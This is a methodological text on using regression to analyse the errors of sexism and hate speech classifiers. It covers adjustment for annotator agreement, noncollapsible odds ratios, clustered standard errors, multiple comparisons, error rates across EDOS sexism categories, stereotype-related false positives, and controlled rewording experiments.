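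Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, simulated a case where adjustment is clearly right. Liu gave female voices 800 hard questions and 200 easy ones, gave male voices the reverse, and drew scores from distributions that depended only on difficulty. Male voices scored 12% higher on average, but when the regression also included the content of the questions, the ratio between the two groups' scores was 1.00, the true value. Adjustment is right here because Liu assigned the questions, so a voice could not affect how hard its question was. Tweets differ because nobody assigned their wording, and civil wording may well affect how annotators vote.

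Both explanations fit the table of 400 messages equally well, so an analyst needs other evidence to choose between them. The analyst could, for example, have people reword some of the messages and ask new annotators to vote on the reworded versions. If agreement falls when only the wording is made more civil, wording causes at least some of the disagreement.

Adjusting for a mediator can enlarge an effect instead of shrinking it. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, women with more education had a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. Adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 points, because education reduces smoking and the adjustment removed that benefit. Adjustment could also reverse an effect on a classifier's errors. Suppose that civil wording halves the odds of an error within each agreement level but also causes the 80% share of low agreement.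 The classifier would still misclassify civil messages more often than other messages overall, at 21% against 16%. The odds ratio would be 1.4 before adjusting for agreement and 0.5 after.

It is also possible that wording and vagueness both affect agreement. Agreement is then a collider, a common effect of two causes, and adjusting for it creates a new bias. If nearly all annotators recognize a civil message as sexist, it probably expresses a blatant opinion, since they could not rely on uncivil wording to recognize it. An uncivil message can reach the same agreement with a milder opinion. Comparing messages with equal agreement would therefore compare blatant civil messages with milder uncivil ones, making civil wording look less harmful to the classifier's accuracy than it is. It would be better to adjust for a separate rating of how explicit each opinion is than for the votes.

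If wording affects both annotator agreement and errors, a regression has to include wording to estimate the effect of agreement, but has to leave agreement out to estimate the total effect of wording. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhea in Kenya, describes this situation and recommends a separate model for each effect. Smit and colleagues cite a review in which about 7 in 10 studies of multiple risk factors instead put everything into one model and read every coefficient as an effect. The 2021 sexism regression also has all its predictors in one formula.

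An analyst should usually report both odds ratios and explain what each one measures. For the constructed data, the analyst could write, "Civil sexist messages have 2.7 times the odds of a miss. Among messages with equal agreement, there is no clear difference." A moderator will mostly need the first sentence, because new posts don't come with five annotators' votes.

### Why odds ratios change when a predictor enters

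An odds ratio can change when another predictor enters the regression, even if the two predictors are unrelated. Suppose that half the messages of each phrasing have high agreement, so that phrasing and agreement are unrelated, and that civil wording triples the odds of an error at both levels of agreement. If the error rates are 10% and 40% for uncivil messages, they are 25% and 67% for civil ones. The averages are 25% and 46%, and the odds ratio between them is only 2.5, although it is 3 at each level of agreement.

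Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example in which the odds ratio is 10 at every value of another variable but about 1.6 overall. This happens because the overall odds ratio is calculated from averaged probabilities, and odds are not a linear function of probability. Differences between error rates do not have this problem. The error rate for civil messages is 15 points higher at one level and 27 points higher at the other, and the overall difference is the average of the two, 21 points.

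Odds ratios from regressions with and without agreement are therefore comparable only if both describe all the messages together. One way to get such an odds ratio from the regression with agreement is to predict each message's error probability twice, once as if it were civil and once as if it were uncivil. The averages of the two sets of predictions give an adjusted odds ratio, which an analyst can compare with the raw one, called the "marginal unadjusted odds ratio" in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*. In the original table of 400 messages, both averages are 25%, so the adjusted odds ratio is 1. The whole drop from 2.7 to 1 therefore comes from the link between phrasing and agreement, and none of it from noncollapsibility.

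### Separate coefficients for false positives and false negatives

The 400 messages were all sexist. When non-sexist messages join them, pooling can hide a large effect. Suppose that a classifier relies heavily on rude words and has these accuracies:

| | Sexist | Not sexist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Uncivil | 90% | 60% | 75% |

With equal numbers of messages in the four cells, civil and uncivil messages are both correct 75% of the time, and a regression on all of them gives phrasing a coefficient of zero. Adding the reference label as a further predictor changes nothing, because sexist and non-sexist messages also average 75% each. The regression needs an interaction term:

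log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.405 − 1.792 × civil − 1.792 × sexist + 3.584 × civil × sexist

For non-sexist messages, civil wording has a coefficient of −1.792, so it divides the odds of an error by 6. For sexist messages the coefficient is −1.792 + 3.584 = 1.792, so civil wording multiplies the odds by 6. Fitting a separate regression to each class gives the same two odds ratios. Separate regressions are easier to read and allow every other coefficient to differ between the classes, but the single regression lets us test directly whether the two effects differ by more than chance.

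The pooled coefficient also depends on the mix of sexist and non-sexist messages, even when the classifier stays the same. If 80% of both the civil and the uncivil messages were sexist, the classifier would fail on 34% of the civil messages and 16% of the uncivil ones, an odds ratio of 2.7. If only 20% were sexist, the two rates would swap and the odds ratio would be 0.37.

Researchers in related fields already analyze different kinds of error separately. For speech recognition, Liu uses one equation for words that the system inserts and another for words that it drops or replaces. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* uses separate regressions to relate the number of false positives and false negatives for each social group to how closely ordinary language associates that group with competence. A one-point increase in this association goes with 20.3% fewer false positives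 but only 9.8% fewer false negatives.

### Repeated predictions of one message

Suppose an analyst trains the classifier five times and collects 2,000 predictions on the 400 messages. If the five versions always return the same labels, the extra 1,600 rows add no information. But software that treats the rows as independent still shrinks the standard error from 0.244 to 0.109, and the interval around the odds ratio of 2.7 narrows from 1.7–4.4 to 2.2–3.3.

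Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that default standard errors can greatly overstate precision in grouped data like these. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect in language model tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so the size of the correction depends on how similar the answers within each group are.

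Standard errors that are too small lead to false findings. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated a speech recognizer that served two groups of speakers equally well, but whose error rate varied between speakers. A significance test should have reported a difference between the groups 5% of the time. With 100 speakers per group and large differences between speakers, a test that ignored which utterances came from the same speaker reported one 42.6% of the time. On real recordings, the same kind of test found significantly fewer errors for men than for women in one part of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read speech, and significantly more in another part. Neither difference remained significant once the regression accounted for differences between speakers.

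The study of hate speech classifiers and stereotypes may have this problem. It trained BERT 100 times and tested each version on a random fifth of 27,665 posts, so its 553,300 predictions cover each post 20 times on average. Its regressions account for how many predictions involve each social group, but the paper doesn't mention correcting for repeated posts. Its standard errors of 0.01 are therefore probably too small.

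Clustered standard errors are one of two common remedies. They leave the coefficients unchanged and correct only their uncertainty. Each row's contribution to the calculation is its residual (the outcome minus the predicted probability) times the value of the predictor. The ordinary formula in effect squares each row's contribution separately, while the clustered formula adds up the contributions from each message before squaring. Five identical rows with contribution r give 5r² under the ordinary formula and (5r)² = 25r² under the clustered one. The variance is therefore five times as large, and the standard error returns to 0.244.

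The usual clustered formula works well only with many clusters, none of which dominates the data. *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Logistic Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2024) shows that it can otherwise be very unreliable. The paper recommends alternatives such as the cluster jackknife, which refits the regression with one cluster left out at a time and measures how much the coefficients move. Clustering by message usually gives hundreds or thousands of small clusters, but clustering by source dataset might give only five large ones, too few to rely on the usual formula. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, also offers the bootstrap, which draws whole clusters at random many times and recomputes the result for each draw.

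The other remedy is a random intercept, which gives every message its own baseline difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × civil + u

Here u is a number specific to the message. The regression assumes these numbers follow a bell curve centered on zero and estimates their spread. A regression that contains such terms alongside ordinary coefficients is a mixed-effects model. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) used one to compare a speech recognizer's errors with and without an added language model, much like the comparison of the two versions of BERT in the sexism study. The regression has random intercepts for each word and each speaker, and random slopes that allow the effect of the language model to vary by word and speaker.

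A random intercept changes the meaning of the odds ratio, which now compares two phrasings at the same baseline difficulty. Because of noncollapsibility, this ratio is usually further from 1 than the one for all messages together. In Mojarad and Tang's results, confusions with a similar-sounding word made up 7.9% of the errors without the language model and 3.3% with it, a raw odds ratio of 0.40. The coefficient in their mixed-effects model has an absolute value of 1.29, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.28, further from 1. Some of the gap may come from other features of the model, but even without them, an odds ratio from a mixed-effects model is not directly comparable with one from an ordinary regression.

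Minimal edits add another level of grouping, because an edit shares most of its words with the original. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends two random terms for tests with this structure, where several questions belong to one group: one for the group and another for each question within it. The group term alone doesn't account for two models answering the same question. For a sexism classifier, each original and its edits would form a group, and each text would also have its own term.

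More predictions per message are a poor substitute for more messages. Similarly, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that extra utterances reduce the noise in each speaker's error rate but not the differences between speakers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) analyzes 45,402 answers by 38 language models to 60 economics tasks, collected over five rounds, with standard errors clustered by task and model. Averaging the five rounds reduces the data to 9,113 rows but leaves the standard error of the main coefficient at 0.0267.

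### Overlapping predictors and sparse cells

Phrasing and agreement are correlated in the table of 400 messages, so the standard error for civil phrasing rises from 0.244 to 0.308 when agreement is added to the model. The adjusted comparison depends mostly on the two small cells, the 40 uncivil messages with low agreement and the 40 civil messages with high agreement. If these cells held 10 messages each and the large ones 190 each, with the same error rates, the standard error would be 0.565 and the interval for the odds ratio would run from 0.33 to 3.0. If the small cells were empty, the data could not separate the effects of phrasing and agreement.

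Counting the messages in each combination of predictors before fitting reveals this problem. The most effective remedy is to collect more messages of the rare combinations, since more of the common ones add little. Another is to merge predictors or categories that the data cannot separate and report one effect for both. Matching is a weaker option, because pairing each civil message with an uncivil one at the same level of agreement would use only 160 of the 400 messages and raise the standard error to 0.389. Liu and colleagues criticize matching for discarding informative data, and prefer to keep all the data and add the other variable to the regression.

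A cell can also have enough messages but no errors. Suppose a rare content category has 6 messages, all classified correctly, and the reference category has 50 errors in 200 messages. The odds of an error in the rare category are zero, so its coefficient would be minus infinity. Software typically returns a very large negative coefficient with a very large standard error, sometimes without a warning.

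Penalized estimation keeps such coefficients finite by adding a penalty for extreme values. David Firth proposed the most common version in 1993. For a comparison of two groups, it is equivalent to adding half a message to each of the four counts. The odds ratio becomes (0.5 / 6.5) / (50.5 / 150.5) = 0.23, with a rough 95% interval from 0.01 to 4. Such a wide interval is appropriate because six messages provide almost no information about the category. Herron and colleagues suggest merging groups that are too small into an "other" category. This gives a more precise estimate but hides any differences between the merged groups.

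### Many comparisons

The 2021 sexism regression has about 27 coefficients, not counting the intercept. If none of the predictors had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 75%. Comparing every pair of categories adds more tests, because four content categories alone make six pairs.

Choosing comparisons after looking at the results has a similar effect. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) compares all pairs of groups with a mixed-effects regression and, for age, reports how the group with the lowest error rate differs from the others. Whichever group has the lowest rate has it partly by luck, so comparisons with that group tend to exaggerate the gaps.

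The evalci library implements two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. With six tests, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/6, the next with 0.05 × 2/6, and so on, and accepts every finding up to the last one that passes. If the six p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, Holm's method accepts one finding and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four.

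Holm's method suits a paper that will make a firm claim about a particular category, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for categories to investigate further. Either correction must cover every comparison the analyst ran, including unreported ones. Tukey's method, often used to compare all pairs of groups, is only approximate in mixed-effects models, according to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*.

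### Agreement as a number or as categories

Entering agreement as a number assumes that each one-annotator difference has the same effect, which can distort the results. Suppose the 200 high-agreement messages consist of 100 with five agreeing annotators and 100 with four, and both groups have a 10% error rate. The error rate then changes only when agreement drops from four annotators to three.

| Annotators agreeing | Actual error rate | Fitted with agreement as a number |
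|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 6% |
| 4 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 38% |

If the number of dissenting annotators is entered as a numeric variable, the fitted odds of an error triple with each dissenter. In the data, the first dissenter has no effect and the second multiplies the odds by 6. Dummy coding avoids this mistake by estimating the effect of each count separately. A numeric variable makes more sense when each message has dozens of annotators, or when some counts have too few messages for a separate estimate.

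### Predicted probabilities beside odds ratios

The same odds ratio can describe a trivial or a large difference in error rate, depending on the baseline rate. For example, an odds ratio of 2.7 raises an error rate from 1% to 2.7%, from 16% to 34%, or from 50% to 73%.

Also reporting the average predicted error rates for civil and uncivil phrasing solves this problem. For the table of 400 messages, the averages are 34% for civil and 16% for uncivil phrasing when the regression leaves out annotator agreement, and 25% for both when agreement is included. The difference between the two averages also needs a confidence interval, which a bootstrap over messages can provide.

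A linear probability model fits a straight line to outcomes coded as 0 or 1, so its coefficients can be read directly as percentage-point differences. *HumBEL* (2023) uses one to analyze a language model's errors on questions about pairs of words, controlling for the age at which people usually learn the words. On the 400 messages, this model would give an error rate of 10% for uncivil messages with high agreement, no change for civil phrasing and 30 points more for low agreement. However, it can predict error rates below 0% or above 100%, particularly when errors are rare.

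### What to report

A report of an error regression should contain:

- the classifier, its version and threshold, and whether the outcome codes an error or a correct output as 1
- the number of messages and errors in each combination of the main predictors, separately for harmful and harmless messages
- the full formula, with the reference category of each predictor and the coding of agreement
- every coefficient with its confidence interval, separately for false positives and false negatives
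- results with and without agreement, and the question that each answers
- the number of distinct messages as well as the number of predictions, and the method of handling repeats
- any categories that the analyst merged and any penalty in the estimation
- the number of comparisons, including unreported ones, and the correction for them
- predicted error rates beside the odds ratios
- the predictions themselves, so that other researchers can refit the regression

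## Message content: sexism categories and groups mentioned

Samory and colleagues found that BERT made more errors on endorsements of inequality, but didn't report how many more. Later studies measured how errors vary with the kind of sexism and the social groups a message mentions. Their results require careful interpretation because the kinds of messages that classifiers get wrong also tend to be rare in the training data and disputed among annotators.

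### Kinds of sexism in EDOS

EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) is a dataset of 20,000 English comments, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, describe the dataset and the competition they ran on it.

The labels form a three-level hierarchy, and each level was a separate task in the competition. Task A was to decide whether a comment is sexist. Task B was to sort the sexist comments into four categories: threats, derogation (open insults and contempt), animosity (implicit or subtle sexism) and prejudiced discussion (denying or justifying discrimination). Task C divided these categories into 11 types. Animosity, for example, consists of casual slurs, claims about innate gender differences, backhanded compliments and condescending explanations.

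Some of these types describe wording as much as opinion. For example, a casual slur is a gendered swearword that the writer doesn't aim at women, and the 2021 codebook would record it under phrasing. A coefficient for an EDOS category can therefore mix the effects of content and phrasing.

Three trained annotators, all women, labeled each comment. An expert decided the label when they were not unanimous about Task A, or when no two of them agreed on a category or type. The reference label can therefore differ from the majority vote.

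### Which sexist comments the best systems missed

The ten best systems in Task A misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments. Of these errors, 62 were false positives and 100 false negatives. Animosity accounted for 41 of the false negatives, derogation for 34, prejudiced discussion for 16 and threats for 9. Kirk and colleagues had expected this pattern because animosity is often implicit and threats are usually explicit.

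But the test set contains far more animosity than prejudiced discussion, and dividing by the size of each category changes the order.

| Category | Sexist test comments | Missed by all ten systems | Miss rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% | reference category |
| Threats | 89 | 9 | 10% | 1.4 (0.6–3.0) |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% | 1.7 (1.1–2.8) |
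| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% | 2.5 (1.3–4.8) |

Prejudiced discussion has the highest miss rate, which fits the 2021 finding because it is the category closest to endorsements of inequality. The systems did not miss threats less often than derogation, even though threats are supposed to be the most explicit category. The odds ratio between prejudiced discussion and animosity is 1.5, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.7, so it is unclear from these data which of the two is harder to detect.

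These miss rates include only comments that all ten systems missed, so any single system would have missed more. Errors shared by all ten systems are also unusually likely to be labeling errors. Two of the organizers read 100 of the 162 comments and attributed 24 of the errors to the annotators, though they considered 9 of those debatable.

The genuine false negatives included backhanded compliments, jokes that rely on a stereotype, slang and irony, but also some explicit comments about violence phrased as questions. The genuine false positives included comments that condemned sexism, neutral descriptions of anti-feminist groups and criticism of one particular woman. A category coefficient would not have shown any of these patterns.

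In Task B, systems sorted comments already known to be sexist into categories. The ten best systems correctly identified 82% of threats, 74% of derogation, 66% of animosity and 60% of prejudiced discussion. They mislabeled 29% of animosity as derogation. Kirk and colleagues caution that because the categories differ in size, it is hard to tell whether these errors come from the comments themselves or from having too few examples of some categories.

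### Separating category from agreement and training data

In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) calculated how often all three EDOS annotators chose the same type. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) report F1 scores by type for a small fine-tuned language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and for a system that passes uncertain comments to larger models for debate. The table combines figures from both papers with the number of training comments.

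| Type | Training comments | Annotators unanimous | F1, fine-tuned model | F1, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of harm | 56 | 16.2% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Incitement to harm | 254 | 19.8% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Descriptive attacks | 717 | 17.9% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 673 | 16.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Dehumanizing attacks, sexual objectification | 200 | 13.9% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
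| Casual slurs | 637 | 28.9% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Innate differences and stereotypes | 417 | 6.8% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Backhanded compliments | 64 | 0% | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Condescending explanations | 47 | 2.9% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 75 | 8.4% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Supporting systemic discrimination | 258 | 9.8% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The agreement figures concern the type of sexism. Three annotators who all find a comment sexist but choose different types count as fully disagreeing. The 0% figure for backhanded compliments therefore doesn't mean that annotators disagreed about whether these comments were sexist. It can help explain errors in naming the type, which the F1 scores measure, but not the misses in Task A.

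The fine-tuned model tends to do worse on types that annotators disagree on more. Across the 11 types, the rank correlation between agreement and F1 is 0.74. But the number of training comments also correlates with both F1 (0.80) and agreement (0.60), and 11 types are too few to separate the effects of agreement and training data.

Comparisons between individual categories support different explanations for the model's scores. The model does much worse on threats of harm than on stereotypes, even though annotators agree far more on threats. Threats have only 56 training comments and stereotypes have 417, so here the scores follow the amount of training data. Incitement to harm and support for systemic discrimination have almost the same amount of training data, yet their F1 scores are 0.63 and 0.24, so training data can't explain this gap. Agreement could explain it, since it is twice as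 high for incitement. The content could too, because a call for violence may be easier to recognize than an argument for inequality.

A regression that predicts errors on individual comments could help separate the effect of annotator agreement from the effect of comment type, because agreement varies among comments of the same type. Kirk and colleagues released every annotator's labels, so other researchers could fit one. However, a regression with a coefficient for each type couldn't also estimate the effect of the number of training comments, because that number is the same for every comment of a type.

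The other obstacle is a lack of comparable comments. The annotators were unanimous on about 263 of 910 casual slurs, but on only 2 of 68 condescending explanations and none of 91 backhanded compliments. A comparison at equal agreement would therefore have to rely on comments that the annotators disputed. For instance, all three chose different types for about 39 condescending explanations and 196 casual slurs. Such a regression could compare disputed condescension with disputed slurs, but could say almost nothing about clear cases of condescension. (Whether to hold agreement constant at all depends on the question, as in the worked example.)

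Changing the training data tests more directly whether it contributes to the low scores. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations on the comments of five rare types, which tripled the number of examples. The average F1 of their group of models across the 11 types rose from 0.52 to 0.56, and to 0.60 when they also gave GPT-4o a definition of each type. With definitions, the models correctly identified 8 more of the 14 condescending explanations in the test set. The test labels and the annotators' disagreements stayed the same, so the low scores were partly due to the training data.

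Alajmi and Pergola use a simulated debate, with no added training examples, when the fine-tuned model's prediction is uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B plays several characters, including a linguist, a psychologist and a victim of sexism, who discuss the comment before another model assigns the label. The F1 for backhanded compliments rose from 0.23 to 0.97, which corresponds to finding all 18 in the test set with one false alarm. The three annotators had not been unanimous on any of the 18, and on 15 each had chosen a different type. Low agreement evidently did not prevent the system from reproducing the final label, perhaps because the system and the experts who settled the disputes both followed definitions closely.

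That result needs replication, since backhanded compliments and condescending explanations make up only 32 of the 970 sexist test comments but account for 83% of the improvement in average F1. The debate also lowered the scores for both types of prejudiced discussion. Alajmi and Pergola attribute this to subtle distinctions that the fine-tuned model learns from the annotators' labels, such as between endorsing discrimination and debating women's rights in good faith. But in Task B, the debate raised the F1 for prejudiced discussion as a whole from 0.54 to 0.85, so the system may recognize the category but confuse its two types.

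### Large language models on subtle sexism

Without the fine-tuned model or the debate, large language models did poorly on EDOS. Alajmi and Pergola gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a simple instruction and no examples, and measured a macro-F1 of 0.73 in Task A and 0.34 in Task C. The best competition systems from 2023 reached 0.87 and 0.56. But these overall scores don't show whether GPT-5.2 failed specifically on subtle sexism. It may have applied a different idea of sexism from the one in the EDOS guidelines, which the competition systems learned from 14,000 labeled comments.

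Psychologists contrast benevolent sexism with hostile sexism, which is openly negative about women. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both. Two researchers labeled 300 speeches that a keyword search had linked to women's suffrage, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They found hostile sexism in 28 speeches and benevolent sexism in 54, while Claude flagged 14 and 32, respectively.

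Claude's flags were mostly right, with a precision of 0.77–0.86, but its recall was only 0.43–0.46. These ranges and the number of speeches flagged imply that it found 12 of the 28 hostile speeches and 25 of the 54 benevolent ones. It missed slightly more than half of both kinds, although Khursheed and colleagues suspect that benevolent sexism may be harder for the model to detect. The sample is too small to rule out a difference. The length of the speeches (a median of 890 words) may have caused some of the misses, since a sexist remark can be a small part of a long speech.

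In the same study, a sentiment classifier rated 77% of the benevolent speeches as negative in tone, compared with 87% of the hostile ones. Benevolent sexism is therefore often negative in tone, at least in Parliament. This is relevant to Samory and colleagues' suggestion that sexism is hard to detect when its tone is positive. However, Claude selected the speeches for this comparison and may have missed the most positive ones.

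*Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025) reports that models performed well overall but had trouble with subtle language. *MuSeD* (2025), a study of Spanish videos, reports that adding images to the text reduced errors from 82 to 72, and that 44 videos were misclassified with or without the images. It attributes such errors to cultural context that models interpret poorly. Misclassified examples support this kind of explanation only if models make fewer errors on obvious sexism, so testing it requires error rates for both obvious and context-dependent sexism.

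Whether a classifier has missed a sexist message also depends on who labelled it. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) cites research by Kirkman and Oswald in which people, especially men, identified hostile sexism more easily, while women were more attuned to subtler forms. Overlooking a backhanded compliment might therefore count as an error under the labels of the all-female EDOS team but not under another group's.

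### Errors by the group a post mentions

Content also includes who a message is about. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) examined whether hate speech classifiers make more errors on posts about groups portrayed in language as cold or incompetent. It is the final version of *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*.

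A widely used psychological theory describes stereotypes along two main dimensions, warmth and competence. To measure them, the researchers used word vectors trained on Wikipedia, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. A group's competence score is the average similarity between its name and 192 words related to competence. Its warmth score is calculated the same way, using 184 words related to warmth.

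The errors come from the 100 rounds of training BERT on Gab posts, with an average F1 of 48.2%. The final paper adds F1 scores of 47.7% for RoBERTa, a related model, and 35.4% for a support vector machine (SVM) that uses only weighted word counts.

For each classifier, the researchers counted the false positives and false negatives on posts that mention each group, and fitted Poisson regressions to these counts:

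log(expected errors) = log(n) + b0 + b1 × competence

Here n is the number of predictions on posts that mention the group. The term log(n) is called an offset, and its coefficient is fixed at 1. Subtracting it from both sides gives

log(expected errors / n) = b0 + b1 × competence

so the regression describes error rates, even though its outcome is a count. The offset is needed because "white" appears in 16,155 predictions and "non-binary" in only 13. Without it, common groups would seem error-prone simply because people mention them more.

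Separate regressions for warmth and competence gave these coefficients:

| Errors and predictor | BERT | RoBERTa | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, by competence | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| False positives, by warmth | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| False negatives, by competence | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| False negatives, by warmth | −0.04 | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

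All three classifiers produced fewer false positives for groups with higher warmth or competence scores. The results for false negatives are inconsistent, and the sign is reversed for RoBERTa.

The coefficient of −0.23 means about 20% fewer false positives per point of competence, but the size of a point is unclear. The original competence scores run only from −0.03 to 0.22. On that scale, the highest-scoring group would have 6% fewer false positives than the lowest. If a point is one standard deviation, or 0.04 on the original scale, the highest-scoring group would have 76% fewer.

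The preprint's standard error of 0.01 suggests that the unit is standard deviations. The roughly 60 groups average 2,285 predictions each, so there can't be more than about 140,000 false positives. Even that many would give a standard error of about 0.07 on the original scale.

### Checking the denominators

The offset counts all posts that mention a group, but only harmless posts can become false positives and only hateful posts can become false negatives. In the following invented example, a classifier misses half of the hateful posts and flags 20% of the harmless ones for each of two groups.

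| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hateful posts | 300 | 100 |
| False negatives | 150 | 50 |
| False positives | 140 | 180 |

Group A has three times as many false negatives per post only because more of its posts are hateful. It also has fewer false positives per post because fewer of its posts are harmless. The correct offset would be the logarithm of the number of hateful posts for false negatives, and the logarithm of the number of harmless posts for false positives.

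The Gab data have this kind of imbalance. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues estimated that the odds of a post having a hateful reference label fall by about 27% for each standard deviation increase in the competence score of the group it mentions. If one point of competence is a standard deviation, BERT's false negatives fall by only 10% over the same increase. The smaller number of hateful posts could account for that entire decrease. For false positives, the imbalance works in the opposite direction, so the true association with competence may be stronger than the reported one.

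The paper defines the error ratios for each group as errors divided by all posts that mention the group, and gives BERT's averages as 0.58 for false positives and 0.12 for false negatives. By that definition, BERT would have mislabeled 70% of the posts that mention an average group. For a group with exactly these ratios, F1 could not exceed 0.46, even if every post that BERT labeled correctly were hateful. The false-positive average would be less surprising if the paper had divided by the number of posts BERT flagged, since more than half of those could easily be harmless when F1 is 48%. It is therefore uncertain whether the ratios of 0.03 for "Buddhist" and 1.00 for "bisexual" show how often BERT flags harmless posts.

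### How much evidence 60 groups provide

Correcting the standard errors for repeated posts would not be enough, because the competence score differs only between groups. The regression has about 60 different values of its predictor, however many posts there are. Some of these values belong to near-synonyms, such as "gay" and "homosexual", so they are not fully independent.

The false-positive ratios have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.24, about 41% of the mean. With competence measured in standard deviations, a rough calculation gives a standard error of about 0.41 / √60 = 0.05 for 60 equally common groups. But a few groups supply most of the posts, so the data provide only about as much information as 20 equally common groups would, and the standard error rises to about 0.09.

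The 95% interval for BERT's competence coefficient would then run from −0.41 to −0.05, and the one for warmth from −0.27 to 0.09. Competence would probably still be linked to false positives, but warmth might not be. False-negative ratios vary even more relative to their mean, so neither of BERT's false-negative coefficients would be distinguishable from zero.

### What causes the association

The association between competence and false positives has several possible causes. BERT may have learned stereotypes from the text on which Google originally trained it. It may also have learned from the Gab posts that the names of certain groups often appear in hateful posts, and then flagged harmless posts that contain those names. Or the annotators' stereotypes may have affected the labels.

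The SVM was trained only on the Gab posts and their labels, yet it also produces more false positives for groups with low competence scores. The association therefore doesn't require stereotypes from earlier training on other text. Such stereotypes may still contribute to BERT's larger coefficient, but BERT also differs from the SVM in other ways.

The evidence on annotators is mixed. In a separate experiment, 857 Americans labeled 56 posts and rated the groups mentioned in them. They applied about 3% more hate labels for each additional point they gave a group for competence on an eight-point scale. In the Gab dataset, labeled by trained annotators, hate labels were instead less common for groups with high competence scores. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that the trained annotators may have been more alert to attacks on marginalized groups, or that Gab users may attack those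 groups more.

The Poisson regressions can't separate these causes, because each contains only a warmth or competence score and the offset. Adding each group's share of hateful posts would help, but that share is correlated with competence and there are only 60 groups. Experiments could separate the causes more clearly. Replacing one group's name with another in the same harmless post would show whether the name itself triggers the error. Retraining BERT on data with the same share of hateful posts for every group would show how much of the association comes from differences in that share.

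## Phrasing: regression coefficients compared with controlled edits

A coefficient for phrasing has the same weakness as one for social groups, because civil and uncivil messages differ in more than their wording. In the 2021 sexism data, many tweets insult one female TV host without being sexist. If BERT wrongly flags them, the cause could be the insults, the host's name or the topic of the show. The regression has no column for a message's topic or target, so the coefficient for "uncivil but not sexist" includes any effect they have. It measures how a kind of phrasing is associated with errors, not whether rewording a message would change the classifier's output.

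### Rewording the same messages

An experiment can test the effect of wording directly by changing only the wording. In an invented example, a classifier flags 60 of 200 uncivil tweets that aren't sexist (30%) and 20 of 200 civil ones (10%), an odds ratio of 3.9. An analyst then has people rewrite the 200 uncivil tweets politely, keeping the same target and complaint, and runs the classifier again.

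| | Polite version flagged | Polite version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Original not flagged | 4 | 136 |

The classifier flags 44 of the polite versions, or 22%. Incivility therefore accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points between the uncivil and civil tweets. The other 12 come from differences that survive the rewriting, such as topic and target. Only the 24 tweets whose label changed provide evidence of an effect, and the standard error of the difference is

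√(20 + 4 − (20 − 4)² / 200) / 200 = 0.024

so the 95% interval runs from 3 to 13 points.

The odds ratio to compare with the 3.9 is only 1.5, calculated from the totals of 60 of 200 and 44 of 200. Dividing 20 by 4 gives an odds ratio of 5, but that ratio compares two versions of the same tweet, as a regression with a separate intercept for each message would. Because of noncollapsibility, it isn't comparable with the 3.9, and it doesn't contradict the modest effect.

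The experiment works only if the polite versions are still not sexist, which new annotators have to confirm. The rewriters may also have made the tweets longer or clearer, in which case the 8 points include the effect of those changes. The result applies to tweets that were originally uncivil, and adding insults to civil tweets could have a larger or smaller effect.

### How HateCheck works

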